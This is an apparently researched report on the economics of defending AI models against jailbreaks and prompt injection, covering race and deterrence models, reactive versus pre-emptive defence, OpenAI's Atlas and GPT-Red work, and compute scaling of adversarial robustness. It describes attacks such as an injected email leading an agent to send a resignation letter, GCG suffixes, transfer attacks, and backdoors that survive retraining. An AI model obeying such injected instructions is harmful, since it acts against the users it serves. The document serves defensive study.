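Testing can slow down over time, but only gradually. If an attack has a 1/2 chance of turning up in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the defender is certain to find it eventually. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the defender has a 1/2 chance of never finding it.

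Repairs that close a whole family of weaknesses also help deter an attacker, because they leave fewer races to win. In the worked case, the attacker wins half the races. Over ten such races on unrelated weaknesses, the attacker would win at least one 99.9% of the time. If a single repair closes all ten weaknesses, there is only one race, and the attacker's chance of winning stays at 50%.

The defender also gains nothing from finding a weakness the attacker would never have used. In ordinary software, both sides may well be looking for the same flaws. The Linux kernel's guidance on *Security bugs* says to treat any flaw found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. The jailbreaks that the two sides find may overlap less, since Timm and colleagues counted more than 100 million ways to combine known techniques.

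Real repairs do stop attacks beyond the one that prompted them, as Peng and colleagues' retrained filter showed, but they can also block harmless requests. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which an open model gave practical help with a harmful request. For each case, they used a language model to write 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts that shared the request's structure or vocabulary. A precise repair makes the model refuse the variants and still answer the harmless prompts.

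Canesse and colleagues tested four repair methods that adjust a model's internal activity as it runs. Some blocked the harmful variants well but also made the model refuse many of the harmless prompts, even when its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Majumdar and Chavan's model doesn't count false refusals as a cost, so it overrates a repair that blocks a family of attacks by refusing every similar prompt. Majumdar and Chavan do suggest checking every update against a growing list of past attacks it must block and harmless prompts it must allow.

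### Why the work never ends

The theorem about finishing applies to a fixed list of attacks. Real lists grow, because a model that can read longer documents or use a new tool is open to attacks that were impossible before. Suppose a new attack becomes possible every day and the defender repairs each one a day later. The defender repairs every attack, but on any given day one still works, and an attacker needs only one. Majumdar and Chavan prove the general version, in which the defender eventually repairs each attack but may never reach a day when all of them are repaired.

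*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that any fixed set of guardrails misses some attack. The number of harmful prompts is unlimited, since adding a harmless sentence to the start of one makes another. The main proof, which adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, is less convincing. It shows that a checker can't prove certain statements about the length of the shortest program that produces a given prompt, but it's unclear why this would let the prompt through. A filter that refused every prompt would also be a counterexample, since it would miss no attacks. Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails, which is the process Majumdar and Chavan model.

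### If the attacker can't see the defence

Deterrence works in the model because the attacker sees the defender's discovery and repair rates before deciding whether to attack. A defender who spends 1.59 can then end all attacks. If the attacker couldn't see the rates, this defender could save money by secretly cutting them, and an attacker who expected that would attack. When both sides choose at the same time, the stable outcome has a discovery rate of 1.91 and a repair rate of 1.24. The attacker then succeeds 23% of the time, and the defender's total cost rises to 2.32.

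Economists have long argued over how clearly the second player must see the first player's choice for moving first to be an advantage. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in observing the choice eliminate the advantage. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* replied that this result depends on forbidding the players to randomise. If they may randomise and the errors are small, there is always an outcome close to the one with perfect observation. But Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games the advantage also disappears if observing the choice costs the second player even a little.

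*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) identifies a class of security games in which the defender should do the same thing whether it moves first or both sides move at the same time. In Majumdar and Chavan's game the order of moves does matter, and the best rates in the example fall from 2.83 and 1.41 to 1.91 and 1.24.

Attackers of AI systems can see how soon a jailbreak stops working, but not how many jailbreaks the provider found privately. Merkle and colleagues concluded that a defender should hide as much of its system as possible, which seems to conflict with deterrence. A provider could hide its system and still deter attackers by keeping its filters secret and publishing how quickly it finds and fixes weaknesses, preferably with figures that an outsider has checked.

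### If the attacker pays along the way

The attacker in the model pays for the whole search in advance, much as a criminal group does when it builds tools or trains people. Someone who sends queries to a chatbot pays as they go and can stop at any time. Suppose each unit of effort costs *c* for every week of searching, and the attacker stops as soon as either side finds the weakness. A week of searching costs *ca* and brings in *ra* × *v*/μ on average, so it pays whenever

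*vr*/μ > *c*

The discovery rate no longer affects deterrence, which now depends only on the repair rate. A defender who finds the weakness sooner also ends the search sooner, which reduces the attacker's costs in the same proportion as the winnings. In the worked case, the repair rate would have to rise from 1 to 4, and doubling both rates would no longer be enough.

Most real attackers probably fall in between. They have some upfront costs, and they can't always tell when the defender has removed the weakness, so they keep spending for a while on an attack that can no longer succeed. Discovery therefore still discourages them, but less than the original model suggests.

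### If repairs don't last

New versions of a model aren't always as well protected as old ones. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran the same two kinds of automated attack on successive Claude models. The attacks succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5 and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

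*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested one automated attack method on four generations of Google's open Gemma models. It succeeded 21%, 19%, 34% and 12% of the time, respectively. Mitra ran the method only three times on each model, so the pattern is suggestive at best, although every run on the third generation succeeded more often than any run on the second or fourth. Attacks developed against one generation worked on another less than 8% of the time, so the third generation's weaknesses seem to have been mostly new. With each new model, defenders may therefore face a mostly new set of attacks rather than what remains of the old set.

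Other games assume that no repair is permanent. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) builds on FlipIt, in which either side can spend resources to retake control of a system at any time. If both sides move at regular intervals and the defender moves half as often as the attacker, the defender holds the system only a quarter of the time. FlipIt suits an intruder who keeps getting back into a company's network, but a single race better describes a jailbreak that stops working once the provider patches it.

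### Putting rough numbers in

Majumdar and Chavan chose their parameters for illustration rather than fitting them to data. When they simulated the race for the worked case, they got a compromise probability of 0.498, compared with the predicted 0.5. This result confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about real attackers.

Some of these quantities can be roughly matched to real figures. The ratio *c*/*r* is what an attacker must spend to find an average of one weakness a week. For universal jailbreaks, FAR.AI's search costs can stand in for this ratio, with a median of $164 for Grok 4.5 and at least $14,200 for Claude Fable 5. Suppose a jailbreak is worth $1,000 a week and keeps working for 11 days after its first use. Sangfor would take about that long to deal with an attack that needs ten days to notice and one to repair. The repair rate is then 0.64 per week.

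Grok's provider would have to find and remove a jailbreak within about 18 hours on average to deter this attacker, while Claude's provider would have at least nine weeks. If a jailbreak were worth $10,000 a week, both times would be a tenth as long. These estimates have all the problems of the search costs they are based on, and an expert who needs only two or three tries would be much harder to deter. They still show how much more time a provider has to find and remove a jailbreak when the work factor is high. A provider whose model is cheap to break can hardly deter attackers by testing and repair alone, however well it organises them.

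### When the harm is immediate

In the model, both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss grow steadily for as long as the weakness stays open. Figures for ordinary data breaches suggest this is only partly true. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) summarises IBM and the Ponemon Institute's survey of 602 organisations. Breaches contained within 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and those that took longer cost $5.65 million.

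The overall averages were $4.99 million and 247 days. This implies that about half the breaches lasted more than 200 days and half less, and that the longer ones lasted at least 1.47 times as long on average. The longer breaches cost only 1.31 times as much, so part of the cost doesn't depend on time. If the shorter breaches averaged 120 days, for example, about $3.7 million of the cost of a typical breach wouldn't depend on its length. Long breaches may also differ from short ones in other ways, so we can't tell from the survey exactly how much a faster response would save.

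Some attacks on AI systems do nearly all their harm at once, such as an injected instruction that makes an assistant send out medical records. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* treats every breach this way, with a single gain for the attacker and a single loss for the defender, and repair speed plays no part in it. Majumdar and Chavan's model can cover both kinds of harm if a successful attacker gets a sum *G* immediately and *v* per week afterwards. The deterrence condition becomes

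*m* ≥ (*r*/*c*) × (*G* + *v*/μ)

Faster repair reduces only the last term. The table gives the chance of compromise when a successful attack is worth 4 in total at the starting rates:

| Attacker's gain | Starting rates | Discovery doubled | Repair doubled | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per week | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 2 at once, then 2 per week | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 4 at once | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

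When half the gain is immediate, doubling both rates no longer deters the attacker. Even instant repair would leave a 29% chance of compromise unless the defender also improved discovery. When all the gain is immediate, repair has no effect on this attack, although it can still stop somebody else from using the same weakness later.

A defender in this position can spend more on discovery or change the system so that less of the harm is immediate, for example by delaying an assistant's outgoing messages.

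## Should defenders act before attacks appear or respond afterwards?

*Pre-emptive defence* is protection an owner adds before anyone has seen a particular attack in use, and *reactive defence* is protection added in response to an attack that has happened. Security advice usually favours acting first, but a defender who looks for weaknesses in advance will spend part of the budget on ones that nobody would have attacked. Several economic models show that waiting can work as well or better if the defender can survive the early attacks.

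### Learning from each attack

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) studies a defender who divides a fixed budget among the steps an attacker could take, such as breaking into a web server, then moving on to a database. Spending more on defending a step raises the attacker's cost of using it. In each round the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and attacks, and the defender learns which steps the attacker used. The defender doesn't know what the attacker wants, and doesn't know a step exists until the attacker uses it.

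The defender gives each known step a weight and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Every attack on a step multiplies its weight by some factor. Suppose the factor is 2, and attackers have used step A three times and step B once. The weights are 8 and 2, so A gets 80% of the budget and B gets 20%. Steps that nobody has attacked get nothing. The factor falls towards 1 as the defender sees more attacks. With ten known steps, it is about 1.21 after 100 attacks and 1.02 after 10,000.

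This caution keeps the defender from overreacting. If the defender always moved the whole budget to the last step attacked, an attacker could alternate between two steps and never pay anything. Under the weighting rule, an attacker who alternates soon faces a roughly even split of the budget and pays about half of it each time.

Barth and colleagues compared the rule with the best fixed plan that somebody with complete knowledge of the system could have made in advance. If the budget is *B* per round, there are *E* possible steps, all equally easy to defend, and *T* attacks take place, the attacker's average profit is higher under the rule by at most

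*B* × (√(ln *E* / 2*T*) + (ln *E* + 1)/*T*)

With ten steps and a budget of $10,000, the difference is at most about $1,400 per attack after 100 attacks, $370 after 1,000 and $110 after 10,000. This guarantee holds for any sequence of attacks, even if the attacker knows the rule.

A similar guarantee covers the attacker's return, meaning total winnings divided by total spending, but it takes far longer to apply. If all ten steps are open to the attacker from the start, the formula guarantees a return within 10% of the return under the best fixed plan only after about 2.4 million attacks. The rule may do well much sooner, but a company that sees a few dozen attacks a year can't rely on this guarantee.

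The reactive defender can also do better than a planner who doesn't know which targets are worth attacking. If only one of ten is, the planner will probably spread the budget evenly, so the attacker's return is ten times what it would be if the whole budget protected that target. The reactive defender sees where the attacks go and moves the money there.

Barth and colleagues assume that no single attack is ruinous, that the defender can move the budget without penalty, and that the defender sees each attack. Red-teamers can switch to a new kind of attack fairly quickly, but redesigning an agent takes much longer. Detecting attacks is often even harder. A company may never find out that its assistant forwarded a file to a stranger, and distillers' queries look innocent individually.

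They advise managers to consider all past attacks but to discount older ones, although the rule they analysed counts old and new attacks equally. Discounting seems sensible for AI systems, whose weaknesses change with each new model, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### Letting attackers find the weakest point

When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But they didn't foresee how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without presenting a card. Böhme and Moore (2010) used this case to illustrate a game they call the iterated weakest link.

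In the main example, a defender protects an asset worth $1 million against 25 possible attacks. The defender knows the price of each defence but has only a rough idea of what each attack costs the attacker. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost about $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. The attacker knows the true costs and, in every round, uses the cheapest attack that still works, provided it is profitable. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

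With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the 11 cheapest attacks and leaves the rest, which cost more than the $25,000 at stake. As uncertainty grows, the best policy depends on whether the defender can add protection later:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, either policy | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
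| 1, one chance to buy | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| 1, can add later | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4, one chance to buy | 0 | 100% | None |
| 4, can add later | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8, one chance to buy | 0 | 100% | None |
| 8, can add later | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

A defender with only one chance to buy defences gives up when uncertainty is high, because a single overlooked cheap attack makes all the other defences useless. A defender who can respond later buys a few defences first and adds others when attacks show they are needed. At an uncertainty of 1, this defender suffers more attacks but gets a better return because they spend less on unnecessary defences.

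Suppose a company has ten weak points, and attackers can profit from three of them, but the company doesn't know which three. Each defence costs $1,500 a round, so defending all ten costs $15,000 a round. Each successful attack costs $25,000. If the company waits, it suffers one attack in each of the first three rounds, adds a defence after each, and then needs only those three defences. By the end of the seventh round, waiting has cost $97,500 and defending everything has cost $105,000. If each attack cost $250,000, waiting wouldn't become cheaper until the 71st round.

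Early spending therefore makes sense when losses are large compared with the price of defence, or when the defender already has a good idea of where attacks will come. Böhme and Moore also found that, when uncertainty is moderate, high upfront costs for security equipment lead a defender who can add protection later to buy more at the start. They counted only the defender's own losses, so waiting can look cheap to a provider whose customers bear the harm.

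### Waiting, defending or resetting

The defender in those models responds after an attack. In *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, Kreidl (2025) asks what the defender should do while an attack is still under way. Kreidl wrote the paper in 2010 and posted it in 2025, after a journal rejected it because reviewers thought the model was too simple.

In Kreidl's model, the system is either operating normally, under attack or failed, and the defender always knows which. During an attack, the defender can wait, take an action that may stop the attack, or reset the system to a clean state. A *pre-emptive reset* restores the system before any breach. The defender does this only after detecting an attack, since with perfect detection there is no reason to reset a system that nobody is attacking. An owner with poor detection might instead reset on a schedule, for example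 by clearing an AI agent's memory after every task. This would remove any malicious instructions saved there, but also the user's preferences.

Suppose an attack begins on half of all normal days, and each day an attack under way has a 10% chance of succeeding. A defensive action costs $3,000 a day and stops the attack 99% of the time. A reset costs $10,000. An attack does no harm until it succeeds, and a reset afterwards always puts things right. Kreidl's formulas give these average daily costs, along with two variations:

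| Situation | Wait, then reset after a breach | Take the defensive action | Reset at the first sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attacks, reliable recovery | $769 | $1,009 | $3,333 |
| Attacks succeed 50% of the time each day | $2,000 | $1,018 | $3,333 |
| Slow attacks, but a reset after a breach works only half the time and each further day of failure costs $10 million | $715,714 | $4,363 | $3,333 |

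In the first case, waiting costs less than stopping each attack, even though the action that stops attacks almost never fails. A defender who waits goes about two days without an attack, watches one for ten days, then spends a day and $10,000 on the reset. That is $10,000 every 13 days, or about $770 a day. Stopping each attack costs about $3,000 every three days, or about $1,000 a day.

Much of this advantage comes from assuming that no new attack begins while an old one continues. Under that assumption, a slow attack that the defender ignores keeps others away. Several attackers can target a public chatbot at once, and waiting would look worse if the model allowed for this. The model also assumes that attackers don't change their behaviour in response to the defence.

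The last row is more relevant to AI. An owner can tolerate a very costly failure if it can be reversed immediately, but when recovery is unreliable, resetting before a breach can be worth the cost. Kreidl found that rare, fast attacks strengthen the case for resetting early. If attacks begin on 1% of normal days and have a 50% chance of succeeding each day, resetting at the first sign of attack is better than waiting, whatever the costs, unless recovery after a breach works at least 98% of the time.

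### The case for acting first

Reactive defence lets attackers succeed at little cost until the defender responds. Under Barth and colleagues' rule, the first use of each attack step costs the attacker nothing. That may be acceptable if the attacker robs only one victim before the defender responds, but in the same time someone with a new universal jailbreak can use it for thousands of requests or post it on a forum.

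Attackers can also use the money from early attacks to fund later ones. Suppose a group has $5,000, and its first attack costs $1,000 to develop and earns $20,000. The group can now afford a $15,000 search for the next weakness. If an early defence had raised the cost of the first attack to $6,000, the group couldn't have started without borrowing, even though the attack would still have been profitable. An early defence makes attackers pay for development before they earn anything, which matters most for those with little money. It can also stop attacks altogether if it meets the deterrence condition.

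Defenders can avoid some of the uncertainty that makes waiting attractive. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's game to security work done before a product's release. This work makes attacks more expensive and reduces the defender's uncertainty about where the weaknesses are. In the example with ten weak points, a test that identified the three profitable ones would let the company defend only those from the start. This would save $66,000 compared with waiting, so the test would be worth buying for any price below that.

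When harm is permanent, the defender has to act first. Barth and colleagues accept that reactive defence is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round" in which to apply what the defender learned. If a model's weights are stolen, the developer can use what it learned only to protect its next model.

### OpenAI's Atlas browser

A company can also attack its own system and respond to what it finds. OpenAI did this with Atlas, a web browser it launched in October 2025 with an agent mode in which a model read pages, clicked and typed for the user. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that soon after the launch, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent.

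OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attacker then revises and retests the injection several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over them.

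The attacker led the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. It also used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, it put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

In December 2025, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a new model that it had adversarially trained on the attacks it found, and strengthened the safeguards around the model. The company also uses successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent. If it sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and put that through the same process.

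OpenAI therefore reacts to attacks, but usually to ones that first succeeded in a simulation. In Böhme and Moore's terms, it finds the weakest point by paying for computing instead of suffering losses. This works only to the extent that the automated attacker finds the weaknesses criminals would use.

OpenAI concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that agent mode gives attackers more opportunities. It didn't publish attack success rates from before or after the December update, or say how long the fix took or whether the new model refused more legitimate tasks. According to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the changes had measurably reduced successful injections. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that red-teaming catches obvious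 failures but doesn't change the underlying problem, which is that nobody has set clear limits on what these agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

OpenAI moved some way towards that view in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which argues that developers should limit the damage a manipulated agent can do. Its example is an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025, which worked 50% of the time in testing. Such attacks resemble ordinary office messages, so filters that look for malicious text usually miss them. OpenAI therefore added a check, also used in Atlas, for attempts to send information from the conversation to a third party. The check either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

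This is pre-emptive defence that doesn't depend on predicting the wording of an attack. It covers only some of the harm because, according to OpenAI, the protection for links doesn't make a web page's content trustworthy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advised security staff in December 2025 to reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection instead of assuming they could prevent it entirely, according to the news site Storyboard18.

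In July 2026, OpenAI published the measurements missing from the Atlas announcement, but for a different model. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger automated attacker, trained against a group of defending models that learned at the same time. GPT-Red succeeded against the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13% of the same set. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports that the model's general abilities didn't suffer and that it didn't start refusing legitimate requests by default.

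GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so this result is little evidence of how it would do against an unfamiliar attacker. TechRepublic gives a 3.77% success rate for indirect attacks on the same model, which is about 75 times as high, although the tests differ. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a family of attacks that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Those attacks now work less than 10% of the time, which may still be enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of agents.

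The approach is also too expensive for most other companies. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing as some of its largest training runs of this kind. Outsiders can also benefit from rehearsing attacks, and a defender who only responds to attacks learns nothing from this private practice. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one and achieved all three of its aims, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

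Nobody can now check how well the hardening of Atlas would have held up over several years, because OpenAI decided to close the browser on 9 August and move its agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI told users to switch because browsers need continuing security maintenance. A defence that relies on constant repair lasts only while someone maintains it. Attacks on AI browsers remain a problem, since Priyadarshini's *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven popular ones and could trick the agents in four into handing over personal data.

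### When to wait and when to act

A simple comparison brings the main considerations together. Suppose protection against one weakness costs *K*, whether the owner buys it now or after an attack. Let *f* be the chance that anyone attacks this weakness successfully if it stays open, and *H* the harm done before the owner repairs it. Acting now costs *K* for certain. Waiting costs *K* + *H*, but only with probability *f*. Acting now is therefore cheaper on average when

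*H* > *K*(1 − *f*)/*f*

With *K* at $20,000 and *f* at 10%, the harm has to exceed $180,000. The table starts with the jailbreak from the recovery example, which does $2,000 of harm a day for 12 days, ten of them before anyone notices:

| Situation | Harm before repair | Harm that justifies acting now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $24,000 | $180,000 | Wait |
| Detection takes 100 days | $204,000 | $180,000 | Act now |
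| Ten people use the jailbreak at once | $240,000 | $180,000 | Act now |
| The attack also leaks data, with $500,000 of permanent harm | $524,000 | $180,000 | Act now |
| The same leak, but the chance of attack is only 2% | $524,000 | $980,000 | Wait |

Fast detection is a reason to wait only if the owner can then stop the harm. If an assistant has already sent out customer records, for example, detection comes too late. The reuse of attacks is a reason to act before they appear if many people use the same attack at once. If they use it one after another, the defender can block most of the later attempts after seeing the first, as Peng and colleagues' filter did.

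The comparison uses averages, so it doesn't apply to losses the owner couldn't survive. It also leaves out deterrence, which would strengthen the case for acting now, and the chance that a new model makes the defence obsolete, which would weaken it.

Uncertainty about where attacks will come is a reason to wait only when each weakness needs its own defence. Suppose one of 50 weak points will cause the $524,000 loss this year, and nobody knows which. Protecting all 50 would cost $1 million, while waiting would cost $544,000, including the repair. A general limit, such as a block on sending customer data to new addresses, would be cheaper than either if it cost $200,000 and prevented the loss whichever weak point the attacker used.

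## Does cheaper computing favour the attacker or the defender?

The comparisons so far have used fixed prices, but AI is quickly getting cheaper for both sides. In experiments on models of a fixed size, attackers have gained more than defenders when both doubled their computing. Larger models narrow that advantage. Outside the laboratory, which side gains more depends largely on the share of each side's costs that goes to computing.

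### Comparing the two sides

To compare the two sides, researchers choose a success rate for the attack, such as 2%. They then measure how much computing the attacker needs to reach it after the defender has spent various amounts on training. They plot the attacker's computing against the defender's on logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. If the points form a straight line with slope *s*, multiplying the defender's computing by *k* multiplies the attacker's by *k*^*s*:

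| Defender's computing | Attacker's computing, slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

When the slope is below 1, cheaper computing helps the attacker, who can keep pace by increasing their spending proportionally less than the defender does. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and computing becomes ten times cheaper. A defender with the same budget buys ten times as much computing, so an attack needs 3.2 times as much as before. But the attacker also pays a tenth of the old price, so the attack costs 68% less. To keep the attack's cost unchanged, the defender would have to buy 100 times as much computing, at ten times the old budget. With a slope above 1, cheaper computing would help the defender.

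The slope doesn't show which side spends more in total. The defender pays once for training that protects the model against all attackers, while attackers pay for each input they attack unless they can reuse what they find.

### What happens as models grow

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested two families of open language models, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most tasks required sorting text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Each of three attacks added a short string of tokens to the text. One picked the tokens at random, and another built the string from a language model's suggestions. The strongest, called GCG, used the target model's weights to work out which changes would help the attack most.

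The team defended the model with adversarial training. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary text. They then measured how much computing GCG needed to succeed on 2% of inputs.

The slope was below 1 at every size they trained this way, up to 11.6 billion parameters in one family and 7 billion in the other. Even so, the defence took little computing. On the spam task, one attack used a millionth as much computing as pretraining the model and fooled it about half the time. Adversarial training that used ten times as much computing as attacking a single input cut that success rate to under 10%.

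With larger models, the attacker needed more computing for each unit the defender had used, at every level of defence. Howe and colleagues suggested that if this trend continued, defence could eventually require less computing than attack.

There are several reasons to doubt that cheaper computing will favour the defender. The largest model went through only 5 rounds of adversarial training, compared with 60 for the smallest, so its curve is based on few measurements. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Spam filters are much simpler than chatbots, and the team didn't adversarially train any model that writes answers. A more capable model is also worth more to an attacker, who will spend more to break it.

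Other uncertainties could help the defender. Howe and colleagues note that some methods generate training attacks with less computing, and that providers can add filters and other safeguards.

### How much more defence a larger model needs

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used data released by Howe and colleagues to answer a related question. Canale registered the method and decision rule before looking at any outcomes, so the analysis could not be chosen for its striking result. The main analysis measured how much computing eight sizes of spam classifier, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, needed for adversarial training before GCG, given 128 steps, succeeded on no more than 10% of inputs.

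The computing needed for defence rose as model size to the power 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.78). The largest model was about 340 times the size of the smallest and needed about 33 times as much defence computing. Defence computing fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of pretraining computing as model size increased.

This result is compatible with slopes below 1. The slopes describe the effect of both sides using more compute on a model of a given size, whereas Canale kept the attack at 128 steps and made the model larger. Each step involves running the model, so 128 steps take about 340 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest. The attacker's compute therefore rose about ten times as much as the defender's, which helps explain why the curves shifted.

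Because both studies use the same experiments, the second can't independently confirm the first. The smaller models also trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly. Canale points out that this probably inflated their costs and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models trained for the same number of rounds, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the difference in training lowered the overall exponent. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49. There was also weak evidence that costs rise more steeply among the larger models (*p* = 0.06), which would make a forecast for much larger ones too optimistic.

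Neither calculation includes the cost of running a larger model for honest users. The advantage is therefore real only if the provider wants the larger model for other reasons. A provider wouldn't choose a model ten times the size just to make attacks more expensive, because every ordinary request would also cost about ten times as much.

Attackers can also avoid most of the extra computing by switching attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* compared chat models from one family with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. GCG needed 20 times as much computing to succeed on half of the harmful requests against the larger model. Running that model takes about 15 times as much computing, so most of the increase came from its size rather than better resistance. An attack that wraps requests in ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much computing against the larger model as against the smaller one.

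An attacker can also run GCG on a small model and then try the results on a larger one. In the same paper, strings developed on a model with 0.5 billion parameters worked on 15% of requests to a different model with 8 billion. Each step of the search took roughly a sixteenth of the computing that a step on the target would have taken, and the target's owner would not have seen the search. However, the success rate soon stopped rising with further computing.

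### Computing spent on the wrong defence

A defender can use a lot of computing and gain little protection if the training attacks are too weak. Canale found that models trained against random tokens instead of GCG never reached the 10% target. GCG's lowest success rates against these models were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task.

Training on a strong attack doesn't always protect a model when the attack changes, either. Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks placed at the end of the text. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the attack was moved to 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted it at the start.

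Safety training can even make another attack easier. *Risk Under Pressure* tested a 4-billion-parameter model before and after further training on harmful requests written in ordinary language:

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the request after each refusal | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

The training helped most against the attack that resembled it. GCG produces strings that look like gibberish, and it became nearly twice as successful.

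Planted backdoors are a more extreme case. In a separate preregistered experiment, Canale planted one in models of five sizes, with up to 14 billion parameters, then tried to remove it with a small amount of further training. A defender who knew the trigger removed it within 256 examples. When the defender did not know the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes. Cheaper computing would help such a defender mainly by making the trigger easier to search for.

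### Spending more computing on each answer

A defender can also use more computing when the model answers. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they reply, and their owners can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes attacks harder. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either on the attacks.

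In most tests with clear rules, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Each level had only 20 successful attacks, so if every attempt at a level had the same chance of working, the true ratio of attempts needed at the highest level to attempts needed at the lowest could be from about 1.1 to 3.9.

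Longer reasoning can raise both the price of each attempt and the number needed. If the price of an attempt rises from 5 to 10 cents, the total rises from 55 cents for 11 attempts to $2.26 for 22.6 attempts, about four times as much. In a prompt injection, though, the victim usually pays for the reasoning. Honest users also pay for longer reasoning on their own requests, but they often get better answers. A provider can limit the expense by reserving long reasoning for high-stakes tasks, as Zaremba and colleagues suggest.

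The defence did little against misuse requests, where the rules were ambiguous. More reasoning helps a model apply a rule, but it can't settle what an unclear rule should forbid. An automated attacker rewrote each request to remove the obvious bad intent, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this success partly to their scoring, since some of the answers counted as failures didn't clearly break OpenAI's policies.

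Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt caused o1-mini to reason less, which made it more vulnerable to attack. Attacks also tended to succeed more often when a model reasoned for unusually long at a given setting, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops. A provider can watch for unusually short or long reasoning, but that adds another monitor to run.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open models. Raising the limit on one model's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions it ignored from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed in any of the models.

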